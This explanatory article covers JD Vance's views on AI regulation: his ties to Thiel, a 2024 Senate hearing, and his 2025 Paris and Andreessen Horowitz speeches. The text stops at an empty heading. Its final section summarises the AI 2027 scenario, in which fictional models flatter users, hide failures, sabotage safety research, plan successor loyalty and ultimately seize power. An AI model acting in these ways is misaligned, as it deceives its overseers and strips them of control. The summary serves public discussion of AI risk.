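# JD Vance on the dangers of AI and on its regulation

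## Vance's career, his ties to Peter Thiel and his views on AI before 2025

JD Vance is an American politician, author and former venture capitalist who has been vice president of the United States since January 2025. He grew up in a poor and troubled family in Ohio, served in Iraq, studied law at Yale and became famous in 2016 with the memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*. Ohio elected him to the Senate in 2022. He has mostly argued against new regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), but he has also said that parts of the technology's future worry him. He expressed both views before he became vice president, though the worries he voiced as a senator were narrower than his later ones.

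A vice president decides very little about AI. The Constitution lets him break ties in the Senate and take over if the president dies or leaves office. Vance cannot sign or veto bills, or issue executive orders, which both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have used to set AI policy. Agencies such as the Commerce Department, which controls exports of advanced chips, answer to the president. Vance has access, an audience and whatever tasks Trump gives him. Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, predicted during the 2024 campaign that Vance would matter most outside policy, by persuading Trump in private as Mike Pence had done in the first term. A Vance speech on AI is therefore evidence of what the administration wants, or of what he is urging it to do, and is seldom a decision in itself.

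Some terms recur in the arguments about him. *AI safety* means work and policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of control. *Existential risk* from AI is the possibility that AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. Leaders of some frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models of their time, have warned of such dangers and asked for rules. Their critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to gain an advantage over competitors.

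Vance has ties to two factions on the American right. The *tech right* consists of investors and founders, many from Silicon Valley, who back Republicans and want few limits on technology. The *populist right* is the part of Trump's coalition that puts workers, families and national sovereignty first and distrusts large technology companies. In GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions*, Jon Lieber of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, described Vance with a riddle: "What do you get when you cross a tech bro with a luddite?"

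### The ties to Thiel

Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal, gave a talk at Yale Law School in 2011, when Vance was a student there. Thiel argued that technological progress had stalled and that, as a result, ambitious graduates were competing for a shrinking number of prestigious jobs. In a 2020 essay for the Catholic magazine *The Lamp*, quoted by LGBTQ Nation (2024), Vance called the talk "the most significant moment of my time at Yale Law School". He credited Thiel with turning him away from corporate law. Thiel's Christianity also made an impression on Vance, who was then an atheist or close to it and has since become a Catholic.

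Vance followed up the talk with an email asking about openings in Silicon Valley, according to Reader Supported News' *Inside the Powerful Peter Thiel Network That Anointed JD Vance*. He got his first job there, at the biotech company Circuit Therapeutics, on Thiel's recommendation. LGBTQ Nation, citing the *New York Times*, dates this to 2013. In 2016 Vance became a principal at Mithril Capital, a venture fund Thiel had co-founded, and he stayed until the spring of 2017.

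How much he did there is unclear. *Peter Thiel gave J.D. Vance his start in venture capital* (Webster, 2024) reports that neither of two former colleagues could name a significant deal he had worked on, and one recalled never seeing him in the office. Crystal McKellar, a former managing director, remembered him as "a great VC". *Hillbilly Elegy* came out that year with a blurb by Thiel, and Vance spent much of the year promoting it. He did more at his next employer, the investment firm Revolution, where by one account he led or co-led 14 deals, some of them in defence and AI startups.

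Vance then founded his own fund, Narya, in Ohio with Colin Greenspon, and they raised over $93 million from backers including Thiel and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as Fortune (2024) reported. 404 Media's *AI Maxers Thrilled with Trump’s Vice President Pick JD Vance* also lists Marc Andreessen as a backer. Andreessen's venture firm invests heavily in startups, and he is among the loudest opponents of AI regulation.

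Thiel's largest stake in Vance was the $15 million he put behind the 2022 Senate campaign, which according to *Politico* was the most anyone had ever given for a single Senate race. In 2021 he had also arranged an introduction to Trump, and he reportedly accompanied Vance to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where Vance sought advice before declaring his candidacy. The introduction mattered at least as much as the money, because in 2016 Vance had called Trump "reprehensible" and voted for a third-party candidate. In 2021 Vance told *Time* that if he cared about the people he claimed to care about, he needed to "suck it up and support" Trump. Trump's endorsement then helped him win. That reversal is a reason for caution in treating Vance's later statements on AI as fixed convictions. Welch sets out possible explanations for it, from ambition to a real change of mind, and does not choose among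 them.

David Sacks is a venture capitalist and podcast host whom Trump later made his White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco house, where some of the guests urged Trump to pick Vance as his running mate. *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs’ Populist* (Wright, 2024) cites the *New York Times* for this account. That July, the newsletter Transformer wrote that Thiel, Sacks and Elon Musk had "apparently" lobbied Trump for Vance. The fundraiser is well documented, but there is less evidence for the private lobbying, and nobody outside those conversations can say how much it influenced Trump.

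Vance's documented ties to Thiel are two jobs, one blurb, a share of the capital for Narya, $15 million and an introduction. Vance says Thiel influenced his choice of career and his faith, but people have had to infer any influence on his AI policy. For example, the University of Queensland's *Libertarian tech titan Peter Thiel helped make JD Vance* (2025) finds "echoes of Thiel's voice" in Vance's speeches, above all in the idea that American decline comes from technological stagnation. The resemblance exists, but plenty of people on the right have complained of stagnation, so it doesn't show that Vance got the idea from Thiel.

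Wright offers a better argument, based on the interests of the companies and investors involved. In 2024, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were saying that AI needed regulation. Venture capitalists who backed smaller companies replied that these firms wanted rules that would lock in their lead. Thiel had invested in open-source AI companies, Andreessen championed them, and Vance took the venture capitalists' side. This argument fits what Vance said but not everything about his backers, since Schmidt, who had run Google, also put money into Narya, and Vance went on to call for Google's breakup.

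### What Senator Vance said about technology

Vance wanted more government intervention against the large platforms. "It's time to break Google up", he wrote on X, in response to a claim that Google News favoured left-leaning outlets. A few days later, at a competition-policy event called RemedyFest, he said Lina Khan, Biden's appointee as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, was one of the few people in the administration doing "a pretty good job", according to a report carried by TechYes. This was unusual for a Republican, and Khan also favoured regulating AI. Vance was mainly concerned about speech. He thought a handful of companies in the San Francisco Bay Area had too much control over what Americans read, and that Google and Facebook had distorted the country's politics.

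Vance did not object to the state directing industry, either. He called the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories in the United States, "a great piece of legislation", and in that year's Senate debate against the Democrat Tim Ryan he said he would go "much further". His motive was China. He said a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made, would throw the United States "into a Great Depression". He told the *New York Times* that "military power is downstream of industrial power". Welch, who collects these remarks, notes that one could now say the same of AI, though Vance was then talking about factories.

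Vance supported open-source AI. The developer of an open-source, or "open-weight", model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Early in 2024 Google's Gemini had produced pictures of Black Vikings and Black American founding fathers, and many conservatives took this as proof that large companies were building their politics into their products. Vance's answer was to let open models multiply, so that no single company's slant could dominate. The *AI Safety Newsletter*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research group that works on catastrophic risks, reported in July 2024 that he regarded open weights as the best protection against left-wing bias and dismissed their dangers.

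Open models carry two main dangers. A developer cannot recall published weights, so people who download them can use them in ways the developer would have blocked, and rivals can download them too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said in March 2024 that most of China's home-grown models were built on Llama, Meta's open model. Wright points out that this conflicts with Vance's claim that light regulation would help America beat China, and he found no attempt by Vance to resolve the conflict. Vance's position on open models was less unusual, though, than his admirers and critics supposed. *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that two weeks after he joined the ticket, the Biden White House also concluded that there was no need to restrict open models for the time being.

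### The hearing of July 2024

On 11 July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate, Vance spoke at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI. His remarks fill barely a page of the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-732*, but include most of the arguments he later made at greater length.

Vance began by saying, "I fully admit that there are a number of issues I worry about", and gave the example of chatbots so believable that they would help predators prey on children online. He called this a real and bipartisan concern. But he feared that a legitimate worry was being used to justify premature rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have" and keep out the new companies that growth and jobs depended on. He was also suspicious of the chief executives of large technology companies who kept coming to Congress to talk about "the terrible safety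 dangers of this new technology" and demand quick regulation. If Congress acted under that pressure, he said, the result would favour the incumbents over the American consumer.

The witness he was questioning, Morgan Reed, leads the App Association, a trade group for small software companies. Reed agreed, and in answer to other senators he explained how the capture would work. If a federal agency had to license large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a company worth trillions of dollars would have the lawyers and time to get through the process, but a startup with a better product might not. The country would then end up with a handful of licensed firms, he said.

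That mechanism is plausible, and economists would recognise it from other industries. But two other witnesses at the same hearing gave reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told senators that some big technology companies were arguing in policy papers that regulators should look only at their models' outputs and ignore how the models were trained. Incumbents were therefore fighting some rules while asking for others. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that Google, Meta and Amazon could bear far stricter requirements than small businesses, and favoured a tiered system. Such a system would answer much of Vance's objection without giving up on regulation. The argument also has a gap, however the rules are designed, because a warning that profits a company can still be true.

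Reed and Vance both disliked licensing but agreed on little else. The written testimony of Reed's association criticised the FTC's inquiry into AI investments and partnerships, and it defended the freedom of Amazon, Microsoft and Google to supply computing power to AI projects, including their own. Vance had been praising the FTC's chair for going after such companies.

Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, spoke directly after Vance at the hearing and made the same argument in harsher terms, accusing the Biden administration and big tech of an "unholy alliance" to crowd out competitors. Since another Republican senator was making the argument too, Vance need not have learned it from a mentor in Silicon Valley. But it was not yet party doctrine. John Thune of South Dakota, another Republican on the committee, was promoting a bill he had written with Democrats that would set basic safety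 requirements for the riskiest uses of AI.

In his last minute, Vance said one benefit of a federal system is that some states pass smart laws and others stupid ones, and the country can learn from both "before projecting a national regulatory regime without any experience". Reed replied that he did not want "31 flavors" of privacy law. They were discussing data privacy rather than AI specifically, but Vance's remark is relevant to the later fight over preemption, in which federal law would override state AI laws.

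Supporters of fast AI development were delighted with the hearing, and some shared the sentence "The solution is open source" as though Vance had said it there. VentureBeat said in *Trump V.P. pick J.D. Vance praised for comments* that it could not verify the quote, which appears in neither the official record of his remarks nor Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

### What was in place by January 2025

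By the time Vance took office, he already suspected that safety warnings serve incumbents, a view he expressed in Paris the following month. He was also already complaining about left-wing bias and worrying about children online, the one AI harm he named without being asked.

The race argument holds that the United States cannot restrain its AI development alone because China would then overtake it. This argument was only partly Vance's. Wright credits him with the general view that a hands-off policy would help against China. At the July hearing, Schmitt asked whether regulation would give America's adversaries an advantage; Vance did not bring it up. Trump himself gave the clearest version of the argument from his camp. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, recalled him saying over dinner that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because otherwise China would.

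Observers at the time disagreed about Vance's position. The Center for AI Safety thought he might oppose Big Tech rather than favour deregulating AI in general. Lieber told GZERO Media that Vance opposed centralised power, and expected someone who put working families first to be fairly hostile to policies that sped up disruptive technology. Lieber also guessed that few actual restrictions would follow. The evidence best fits an interpretation close to Lieber's, that Vance distrusted concentrated private power over information and could therefore favour antitrust suits and open models while opposing licences. This view is coherent, but it does little to address a danger that would remain whoever owned the technology.

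Vance did not mention loss of control, a danger of that kind, at the hearing. GZERO Media reported that he had called the companies' focus on existential risk a lobbying tactic, but his recorded words refer only to unspecified "safety dangers". The harm he described was a human predator misusing a chatbot. Wright and the Center for AI Safety both reviewed his views on AI that July, and neither attributes to him a fear that AI systems might escape human control, though he may have held one privately. Trump had sounded more alarmed in public than his running mate, calling AI perhaps "the most dangerous thing out there" in February 2024.

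## The Paris speech and the case against AI regulation, February and March 2025

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, Vance gave his first major policy speech as vice president at an international summit in Paris. He said governments were too worried about AI and too slow to build what it needs. He had made several of the same points to the Senate Commerce Committee the previous July, but in Paris he spoke for the administration, and his audience included the people who write Europe's rules.

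### The earlier summits and Trump's orders

The Paris meeting was the third in a series. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* counts 28 signatories to the resulting agreement, including the United States and China. They accepted that the most advanced AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as the main areas of risk. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories also wrote of "enormous global opportunities", but they wanted the companies that build the most powerful systems to explain how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities, in particular "to prevent misuse and issues of control". A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, also concentrated on safety.

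The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called his meeting an AI *Action* Summit. He hosted it with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi (Deseret News, 2025). *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) listed the heads of OpenAI, Google and the French AI company Mistral among the expected guests. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The hosts had therefore begun to shift attention from safety to investment before Vance spoke.

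The change was sharper in Washington. Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, which AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AI Law Wiki says this second order revoked Biden's, but a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* attributes the revocation to the 20 January order, and the text of 14179 already refers to Biden's order as revoked.

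In Executive Order 14179, Trump made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave three White House advisers, including David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, 180 days to write a plan for doing so, which became the AI Action Plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever hindered the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. Trump gave Vance no task in the order. The order applies mainly to government rather than to private companies, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. The word "safe" occurs in Trump's order only once, in the title of Biden's order.

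### What Vance said in Paris

Vance's *Remarks* (2025) took a little over fifteen minutes to deliver and run to about 2,400 words in transcript. He began by saying that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he described as the title of an earlier conference. An analysis carried by The Journal took this as a dig at Kamala Harris, his predecessor, who had spoken at the first summit. Vance then announced four points.

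Vance began with American leadership, saying that American AI would remain "the gold standard" and that the United States would be the partner other countries chose. He claimed that the country had every component of the "AI stack", from chip design to applications, and promised that the most powerful systems would run on chips designed and manufactured by Americans. The manufacturing promise was the ambitious part, because the country depended on Taiwan for chips, as he had warned when he was a senator. He invited other countries to work with America and did not reject international rules altogether, but he wanted rules that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

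Vance's second point was a warning that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". His examples were two EU laws that are not mainly about AI. He complained that the Digital Services Act made American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He also said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left small firms paying endless legal costs or risking huge fines, and that some had chosen to block European users instead. He did not mention the obvious target, the EU's AI Act, which had taken effect six months earlier.

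Vance's third point was that AI must be free of ideological bias. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He found this ridiculous but took it seriously, and promised that the administration would "ensure" that American AI systems were free from bias and never restricted free speech. Trump had used almost the same words about bias in his January order. The promise is odd for someone arguing against regulation, because a government can only ensure that private companies' products are unbiased if it decides what bias is and can make the companies comply. Vance did not say how the administration would make them comply.

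Vance turned last to workers. He said AI "is not going to replace human beings" and that too many leaders of the industry missed the point when they talked about that fear. In law, medicine and manufacturing, he said, nearly all of the most immediate uses of AI supplemented people's work. He expected higher wages, promised that schools would teach students to supervise AI tools, and guaranteed workers "a seat at the table" in all major federal policy decisions. He offered no figures or studies for any of this. His claim about immediate uses was at least testable, but it was much weaker than his claim that AI would not replace human beings.

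### The argument against regulation

Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said the new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators "from taking the risks necessary to advance the ball". He had some evidence for this, since companies do bear costs under the GDPR, and a company that blocks European users has plainly decided that the market isn't worth the legal risk. He also cited an estimate, without naming its source, that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States, and he credited America's "open regulatory environment".

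The investment figure is weaker evidence for Vance's case than he wanted. America also has deep capital markets, a large domestic market and most of the leading AI companies, and Vance did not try to separate their effect from that of light regulation. Biden's order had also been in force for almost fifteen months before Trump revoked it, yet the United States was still, in Vance's words, "the leader in AI". So either the existing policies that Trump said acted as "barriers" to innovation were low barriers, or the American lead did not depend much on their absence.

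European leaders accepted part of Vance's argument. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the summit that "we have to cut red tape and we will" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). But she disagreed with him about how far to go. Vance did not answer her argument that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", which implies that some rules help the industry, since people are slow to adopt technology they distrust.

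Vance next asked the leaders in the hall who was demanding the most aggressive regulation, and said it was very often people who already had an advantage in the market. Morgan Reed had explained to the Senate how licensing could shut out startups, and other rules can work in a similar way. Much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size, so a large company may dislike a rule and still benefit from it, because it hurts smaller competitors more. When such a company asks for safety rules, its request is weak evidence that the public needs them. Vance's stated conclusion was only that leaders "ought to ask" whether a proposed rule would benefit the people or the incumbent.

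His GDPR example supports his claim about costs, but he named no company or proposal to support his claim about who was asking for regulation. He could have pointed to the calls for regulation from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024. But by the time of the summit, Adamson and Madhani report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Some of those calling for control also had no market position to protect. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander in charge of modernising the alliance's forces, said that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything".

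Altman's answer shows a weakness in Vance's test, because suspicion of companies that ask for rules applies equally to companies that ask to be left alone. By February 2025, the test would have given reason to doubt Vance's own policy as well. It also doesn't settle whether to adopt a rule that would both protect the public and help an incumbent. The committee had heard one way around that problem in July, when Ryan Calo proposed stricter duties for the largest firms.

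As a senator, Vance had wanted to break up Google. In Paris he warned of "massive players" who would use AI to censor people or control their thoughts. He promised laws that would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field, but he did not mention antitrust. A London Business School commentary on his European trip objected that people must not overlook competition amid the talk of American dominance.

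Vance's remaining premise was about what it takes to win the AI race. He said that AI was "hungry for reliable power and high-quality semiconductors", and that too many of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. His claim about what AI needs was well founded, and few people at the summit would have disputed it. Von der Leyen announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" there, and the participants discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits. Vance gave no evidence for his claim about Europe's decline.

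But the need for power plants is no argument against safety rules. Engineers can build a power station while other people test a model for dangerous capabilities. Building and safety rules conflict only where a rule delays construction or the release of a model, and Vance gave no example of a safety rule that had done either. He also did not explicitly make the race argument. He said a lot about "authoritarian regimes" in the speech but never named China.

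Vance's three points, if correct, show that badly made rules are expensive, that large companies may profit from them and that AI needs electricity. To conclude that governments should put safety second, he also needed to show that the harm safety rules would prevent is smaller than the growth lost to them, or that governments can wait and deal with the harm later. He did not argue for either, and most of the disagreement with his critics concerns this missing step.

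### "Hand-wringing about safety"

The best-known sentence of the speech comes from the passage on energy: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Vance went on to say that it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories. He was mostly scolding Europeans for neglecting their industry, not claiming that AI is harmless. But he had opened the speech by saying that safety was not his subject, and here he contrasted safety with building, so people who heard the line as a dismissal were not misreading him.

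Vance came closest to discussing danger directly in a story at the end of the speech. The day before, he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought for the American revolutionaries. It made him think of weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He said AI was another thing that "could be conceived of as dangerous", and that if France and the United States held themselves back, they would endanger what Lafayette and the American founders had set out to create.

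Vance then conceded that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters" and that the focus now had to be on opportunity. He thus admitted that some safety concerns were legitimate, but didn't say which ones, who should deal with them or when. It would be wrong to report that he rejected AI safety outright, but his remark did not commit the administration to any action.

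A sword is dangerous because of the person holding it, and nearly every danger Vance named in Paris was of that kind. He said large companies might use AI to censor people or control what they think. Authoritarian regimes, he said, were using it for surveillance and propaganda and to strengthen their armed forces, and had stolen some of the technology they used. He warned that countries that bought cheap, subsidised equipment from such regimes were "chaining" themselves to "an authoritarian master", which would dig into and seize their information systems. He also repeated his concern about online predators who target children, though mainly to contrast it with the policing of opinions.

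Vance was willing to use state power against foreign threats. He said the administration would protect AI and chips from theft and misuse, and "close pathways" by which adversaries might obtain capabilities that threatened everyone. Such restrictions also burden companies, which lose customers when the government stops them from selling abroad. He therefore objected only to particular kinds of regulation, chiefly rules on content, privacy and safety.

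Vance left out loss of control, in which an AI system does serious harm that nobody intended and people cannot stop it. The comparison with a sword doesn't cover this danger. The Bletchley signatories had already written of "issues of control", and Vandier raised loss of control at the summit. Vance also didn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks by criminals, both of which fall under the risks that the United States had acknowledged at Bletchley. His omissions are evidence of what the administration wanted to stress abroad, but they don't establish what he privately thought.

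### The summit statement

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement, but China signed it. The Canadian Prime Minister's office published the text with 60 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission; CSIS counts 61. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and to be sustainable "for people and the planet". They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but promised little more than to keep working on transparency and on the risks to reliable information.

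They did not mention loss of control either. Signing would have required almost nothing of the United States on safety, and it is hard to see the refusal as a rejection of strict safety rules, because the statement had none. One of its priorities was to avoid "market concentration", which Vance had just said he wanted to avoid too.

The Law Gazette noted that the Trump administration gave no official reason for not signing. CSIS writes that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Before the summit closed, The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* also mentioned reported American concerns about the wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". Such objections would fit Trump's order, which opposed "engineered social agendas", but these accounts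 of them are secondhand.

Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement was too weak. A government spokesperson said it did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Asked whether Britain was following Washington, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, but the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025)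 that refusing to sign the statement had damaged the country's standing.

### Supporters and critics

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, under which regulators may restrict a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. It preferred "permissionless innovation", in which developers release products without prior approval and the law deals with harms as they appear. This is a serious position with a long record in software, and it supplies some of the reasoning that Vance left out. It works best where the harms are small enough to repair, but the Bletchley signatories had been worried about "catastrophic" harm, which the law may be too late to remedy.

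Conservative commentators saw more in the speech than a defence of free markets. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, read it as a warning to the European Union, Big Tech and the Chinese Communist Party, and unlike many commentators he quoted Vance's concession about safety. A writer at The Free Press called the speech perhaps the best example yet of a "new MAGA fusionism", a mixture of nationalism and techno-optimism, and contrasted America with a Europe that regulates AI but "lacks an actual AI industry". That was an exaggeration, since the founder of Mistral, a French AI company, was on the summit's guest list.

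Business groups approved too. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, welcomed "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The Chamber's support is somewhat at odds with the idea that established companies were the ones pressing for safety rules. The administration treated the speech as settled policy, and *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, an editorial from the government-funded broadcaster VOA, repeated Vance's warning about overregulation.

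Critics objected to both the speech's argument and its manner. Macron said in his closing address that he also favoured cutting red tape, but that people would not trust AI without regulation. Vance had left after his own speech, DW reported, and did not hear him. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the speech a "broadside". It reported that people who worked on AI safety had expected the summit's priorities to change, but had also expected governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley. Several other countries from that process also refused to sign. RUSI's complaint concerned the loss of a forum. Whatever one thinks of the EU's rules, governments that stop meeting about dangerous capabilities will find it harder to agree on anything if those capabilities appear.

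In *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, Nover (2025) summed up Vance's priorities as innovation ahead of both regulation and international accords. According to Vance, a journalist suggested that the speech had highlighted a tension in Trump's coalition between "techno-optimists" and the "populist right". Vance responded with a second speech about this tension.

### The American Dynamism speech

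Vance gave the speech to a friendly audience on 18 March 2025, at the American Dynamism Summit organised by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* presented it as an attempt to reconcile people like Elon Musk with people like Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a leading populist. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), Vance calls himself "a proud member of both tribes" and rejects the idea that they must come into conflict.

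Vance argued that workers and technologists had a common enemy in forty years of globalisation. Its architects had assumed that rich countries could design products while poor countries made them. But the manufacturing countries also became good at design, he said, because the firms that design and the firms that manufacture share knowledge and sometimes employees. He called cheap labour, whether overseas or from immigration, a "crutch" that let companies put off innovating. If tariffs and border enforcement removed it, companies would have to invest in machines, which would make American workers more productive and raise their wages. He combined this with tax cuts, cheaper energy and less regulation for his audience.

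For this to reassure a populist, technology has to make workers more valuable instead of unnecessary. Vance's example was the cash machine. He said that people in the 1970s feared it would replace bank tellers, but that more people now work in "customer service in the financial sector" than when it arrived, and that they do more interesting work for better pay. That group is broader than tellers, so the comparison doesn't show what happened to tellers. More importantly, a cash machine does one task, so the employees could move on to others that it couldn't do. Vance's critics doubted that the same would hold for AI.

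If AI learns to do most of what an office worker does, it becomes a new kind of cheap labour that Vance's remedies would not address. A tariff gives a company no reason to keep an accountant whom American software can replace. In March, Vance did not say what the government would do in that case, insisting only that there was "too much fear" of it.

He understood the fear well, though. He told the audience about a dinner in Silicon Valley in 2016 or 2017, where he had worried that people who lost their jobs would lose the dignity and purpose of work, even if the economy could give them enough money to live on. The chief executive of a multibillion-dollar company said he wasn't worried. When Vance asked what would replace that sense of purpose, the man answered, "Digital, fully immersive gaming." Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to get out. The audience laughed, but the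 story raises the strongest populist objection in either speech, and higher wages would not address it.

Vance also made a rare acknowledgement of influence in the speech, saying that he had been "very moved" by a manifesto that Marc Andreessen had written about America a few years earlier. He went on to call Americans "a nation of builders". He had also contrasted building with worrying in Paris. His praise for the manifesto is stronger evidence that the tech right influenced him than the resemblances people have found between his speeches and Thiel's ideas, although he may have been partly being polite to his host.

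On China, Vance was much more direct than he had been in Paris. He noted that America had built three Liberty ships every two days in the Second World War and now built about five commercial ships a year, while China built more than the rest of the world combined. He asked whether such a regime would pass up the chance to use AI to advance its interests and undermine its rivals. He thought the answer obvious, and concluded that America had to be "tech-forward". He was now making the race argument himself, having left it to another senator in July 2024. He then said, "Yes, there are concerns. Yes, there are risks", but did not say what the risks were, and called for optimism and hope.

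## AI 2027 and the question of a pause, spring 2025

In April 2025, a few weeks after Vance told an audience of investors that AI carried risks without saying what they were, five writers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how companies might build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, and lose control of it. In May, Vance told Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, that he had read it. Douthat then asked him whether the US government could take a *pause*, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems. Vance gave a short answer, and people who worry about AI have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

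### What happens in the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI after losing confidence in its commitment to safety, according to the listing for *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, an earlier episode of Douthat's podcast, *Interesting Times*. He and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They presented the result as a forecast with two endings and warned readers not to take either as advice.

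The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain trains its models above all to do AI research, because a model that helps build its successor makes every later step faster. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a multiplier. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, meaning OpenBrain makes as much progress on training methods in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier rises to 3 in January 2027 and 10 in June. By September it is about 50, so OpenBrain gets through a year of research every week, and it would go faster if it had more chips for experiments.

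In AI 2027, China falls behind, partly because American export controls leave it short of chips. In February 2027, its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 using an insider's access. The American president orders cyberattacks on China's DeepCent in return, but they do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and the sense of an arms race grows.

Meanwhile the models become *misaligned*, meaning they pursue goals other than those their developers intended. *AI 2027* attributes this to how companies train models. A company can write down how it wants a model to behave, but in training it can only reward behaviour that looks right. Outside a few areas where someone can check the answer, it cannot distinguish an honest claim from one that only seems honest. Agent-3 therefore flatters its users and covers up its failures. Agent-4, which is better at AI research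 than any human, has drives to keep doing research and gain influence, and it treats the company's rules as obstacles. It plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain.

OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this but no proof. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to its workings, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes that roughly track what the model is thinking about keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover, though they also give false alarms. The team wants to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain's managers, which has to decide in October 2027 whether to keep using Agent-4.

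The race ending of *AI 2027* was written first because it seemed the most plausible to its authors. In it, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds an Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they come to depend on it. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs persuade Beijing of the same about America, and both countries hand over more of their arms production to the AIs. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace deal that the AIs designed for their own benefit. The following year, the AI that results from the deal kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

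The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* starts with a 6–4 vote to slow down instead. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down. It then builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English so that people can follow its thinking. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. In response, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the leading projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. By February 2028 OpenBrain has a model that does what its developers intended, and it is edging ahead of DeepCent again. But this ending is not meant to be entirely happy. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing later work by the *AI 2027* group, describe the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

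### What the scenario implies for a White House

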